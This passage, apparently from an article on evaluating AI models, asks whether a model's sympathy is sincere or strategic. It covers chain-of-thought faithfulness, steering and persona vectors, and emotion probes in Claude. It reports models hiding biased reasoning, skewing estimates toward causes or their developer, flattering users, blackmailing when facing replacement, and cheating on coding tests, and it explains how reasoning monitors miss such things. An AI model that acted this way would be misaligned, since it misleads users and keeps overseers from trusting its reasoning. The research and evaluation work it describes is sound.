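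- Plan stated: (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.82
- No plan stated: (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

Finding one statement of a plan raises the probability that the model is strategic from 10 to 82 per cent, while finding none lowers it only to 6 per cent. Reading more conversations would help if strategic models sometimes state their plans, but some may never do so.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as the answer the user favoured, and measured how often their reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and was 53.9 per cent overall for hints that appealed to sycophancy. Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. All these figures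 are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A hint comes from outside the model, whereas strategic sympathy would serve the model's own goal. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to strategic sympathy by asking models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would give to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. An unbiased model's estimates would favour the good cause half the time, but those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time.

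Gemini and Qwen models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models mostly wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 called 48 million its honest answer, then kept revising it down to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million. An evaluator who searched only for confessions would have missed this, even though the series of convenient revisions was visible.

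Betley and colleagues also had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst, while mentioning that they might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely wrote that it had affected the estimate. A saver who asked an assistant about a crash could similarly get a biased answer without any sign of the bias in the model's reasoning.

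Some researchers think that such results make written reasoning look less useful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint is not the same as misrepresenting the reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treating the text as a scratchpad for difficult tasks rather than a truthful account. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model planning to win a lonely person's trust over a month might need to write the plan down, but it could write "that sounds exhausting" without working anything out first. The absence of manipulative intent in the written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that a single sympathetic sentence is sincere than that no longer plan exists.

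Evaluators can also test a model's explanations by checking whether they help predict what it does next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 18 others would answer slightly altered questions, with and without the explanations for their original answers. The predictors made 11 to 37 per cent fewer errors with the explanations, but 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. An evaluator could ask an assistant why it was sympathetic and check the answer against its behaviour. If the assistant says it was responding to distress, it should be just as kind to an equally distressed saver who can't buy the fund.

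A stated plan may not be the real cause of a model's reply. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's reasoning may only have justified a habit. To check, an evaluator could delete the sentence about winning agreement from the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the reply is just as warm, the sentence probably didn't cause the warmth. Young describes similar work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models to see whether their answers changed.

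Outsiders often can't make these checks, because companies commonly release only summaries of their models' reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness tests but run them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports.

### How a steering vector is built

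Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model recalculates at each of its many layers. Researchers treat the list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to a trait. To build a steering vector for sympathy, they would:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same messages, one sympathetic and one flat.
2. Run the model on each reply and record the activations at one layer.
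3. Average the activations for each group, and subtract the flat average from the sympathetic one.
4. Scale the result to a length of 1, which gives the vector v.
5. Add a multiple of v to the activations h while the model writes a new reply: h′ = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Suppose the activations consisted of just two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for sympathetic replies and (1, 5) for flat ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8). With α = 2, activations of (2, 3) become (3.2, 1.4).

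The same vector can serve as a detector, or probe. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in v and adding the results gives a score, which rises from −1.2 to 0.8 in this example.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used this method to reduce sycophancy, with about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They also pushed the activations in random directions, since any large push might change a model's behaviour. Random pushes reduced sycophancy too on one of their two models, Qwen 3 32B, so part of the apparent effect may not have come from the chosen direction. Pushing too hard with one vector made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth". Kirk and colleagues had to avoid such breakdowns when they used a steering vector to set their chatbot's warmth.

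In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the method to produce what they call persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated system turns the description into contrasting replies, and the vector is again the difference between the two averages. Developers can use the vector to suppress a trait or to monitor whether it is growing stronger. Kelkar and colleagues report that Chen's team could raise or lower sycophancy this way.

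A persona vector for sympathy should be fairly easy to make. One for strategic sympathy is harder to make, because the contrasting replies used to make it would have to be equally warm and differ only in their purpose.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

The most detailed study of emotion inside a chatbot is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers examined the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions without ever naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in unemotional dialogues.

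The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded equally cheerful.

The model also kept the user's emotion separate from that of its reply. Across eight messages, the emotions active at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those active just before the reply (r = 0.11). The emotions active just before the reply predicted its tone much better than the earlier ones did (r = 0.87 versus 0.59). The "loving" vector rose before every reply, whether the user was frightened of AI, had just lost a job or was complaining about a useless answer.

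Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of representations for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. Neither set is specific to the user or to Claude, and they found no emotional state that persists through a conversation. They do not claim that the model feels anything. In psychologists' terms, the result looks more like cognitive empathy than emotional contagion.

It also suggests that much of Claude's sympathy is a habit, since the "loving" vector rose even when Claude had nothing to gain. When a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were already highly active in the model before it was trained as an assistant. But none of these messages gave Claude a goal that sympathy could serve, so the experiment can't show what would happen if one did.

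Changing the vectors changed the model's conduct:

- Adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher.
- Adding "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent in a test where an earlier version of the model faced replacement. Adding "calm" reduced it to zero.
- On coding tasks that could not be done honestly, cheating rose from about 5 to 70 per cent as "desperate" went from strongly subtracted to strongly added.

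In one conversation, a user feared that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and offered ways to test the idea. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift". This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that models retrained to sound warmer endorse more false beliefs, and suggests that warmth and agreement are linked inside the model.

In the example that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat but left no visible sign of desperation in the text. The tone of a reply, even a calm and kind one, is therefore poor evidence of what produced it.

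### Weakening the goal

A more direct way to test whether a model's sympathy is strategic would be to weaken the model's representation of its goal and see whether the sympathy changes. Unlike in the matched-goal test, both the instructions and the user's messages would stay the same, so no new wording could make the model suspicious. The test might also work for goals that a model learned in training.

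The evaluator could build a vector for the goal of selling by contrasting instructions that offer commission with equally commercial instructions that don't. If the vector doesn't also detect the goal of selling other products, such as phone contracts, it may only represent talk of investment funds. The evaluator would then subtract the vector from the model's activations while the model replies to the saver. The figures below are invented.

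| Instructions | Change to activations | Replies that promote the fund | Sympathy, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the fund | None | 80% | 6.9 |
| Sell the fund | Random push of the same size | 79% | 6.8 |
| Sell the fund | Goal weakened | 25% | 6.1 |
| No goal | None | 5% | 6.0 |
| No goal | Goal weakened | 5% | 6.0 |

Here, weakening the goal removes most of the extra sympathy, and the last row shows that the change doesn't make the model colder in general. If promotion of the fund fell to 25 per cent but sympathy stayed at 6.9, the warmth would probably be a habit or a sales style. If neither changed, the vector would have missed the goal, and the test would provide no evidence about the sympathy.

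No published experiment seems to have done this with empathy. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues came closest in *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which studied whether models' own opinions affect their advice. They first made six models choose sides on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. In new conversations, users leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. When the models argued against the user's side, they failed to disclose an opinion of their own 85 per cent of the time.

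For the three open-weight models, the researchers built a vector from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with a request. Using it to steer the models against their own side reversed the advice of two of them. Qwen's average score fell from 1.29 to −1.76 on a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the model's own side. The third model barely changed, and steering in random directions had little effect.

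Deleting the direction changed nothing, perhaps because the models store the same information in more than one place. An evaluator who tried only deletion might wrongly conclude that a goal had no influence. But a strong push may create the opposite opinion or goal instead of just removing the original. At full strength, it also damaged the text in about half of one model's replies. Pradhan and colleagues found that at half strength, 96 per cent of that model's replies were usable and the advice still shifted the same way.

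Pushing had almost no effect when users asked the models to argue for a particular side, although the models' own opinions were still detectable. A sales goal might likewise be present in a model's activations without affecting the sympathy it expresses, so detecting the goal would not show that it shaped that sympathy.

### What a detector may be picking up

A detector meant to find strategic sympathy could easily end up detecting sad conversations instead. If the savers in the strategic examples are more distressed than those in the honest ones, the vector will partly represent distress. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes probes that identify emotional, logical and credibility-based appeals. These probes don't show whether an appeal is manipulative, because an honest assistant may appeal to emotion too.

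Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defined empathy as a willingness to set aside a task to help someone, and built an empathy vector for each of three small models, using 35 pairs of texts per vector. On 15 new pairs, the vectors separated empathetic from unempathetic texts almost perfectly. But Cadile suggests that one of the vectors may measure "absence of task focus" instead of empathy. That would be a serious flaw in a test for strategic empathy, where being kind is part of the task. An assistant that comforted a saver in order to sell a fund might score as unempathetic even if it sounded warm.

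Good results on test data can also be misleading. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect emotions that a character feels but does not express. It identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that changing it would change the text.

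A vector's meaning may also differ between models. When Cadile had all three models score the same 12 texts, the scores from the other two barely correlated with those from the first (r = −0.06 and 0.18). Kelkar and colleagues made one of their two models less sycophantic by pushing it towards the role of a scientist, and the other by pushing it away from that role. An evaluator would therefore have to build and check a new vector for each model, which requires access to its activations. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer has that access.
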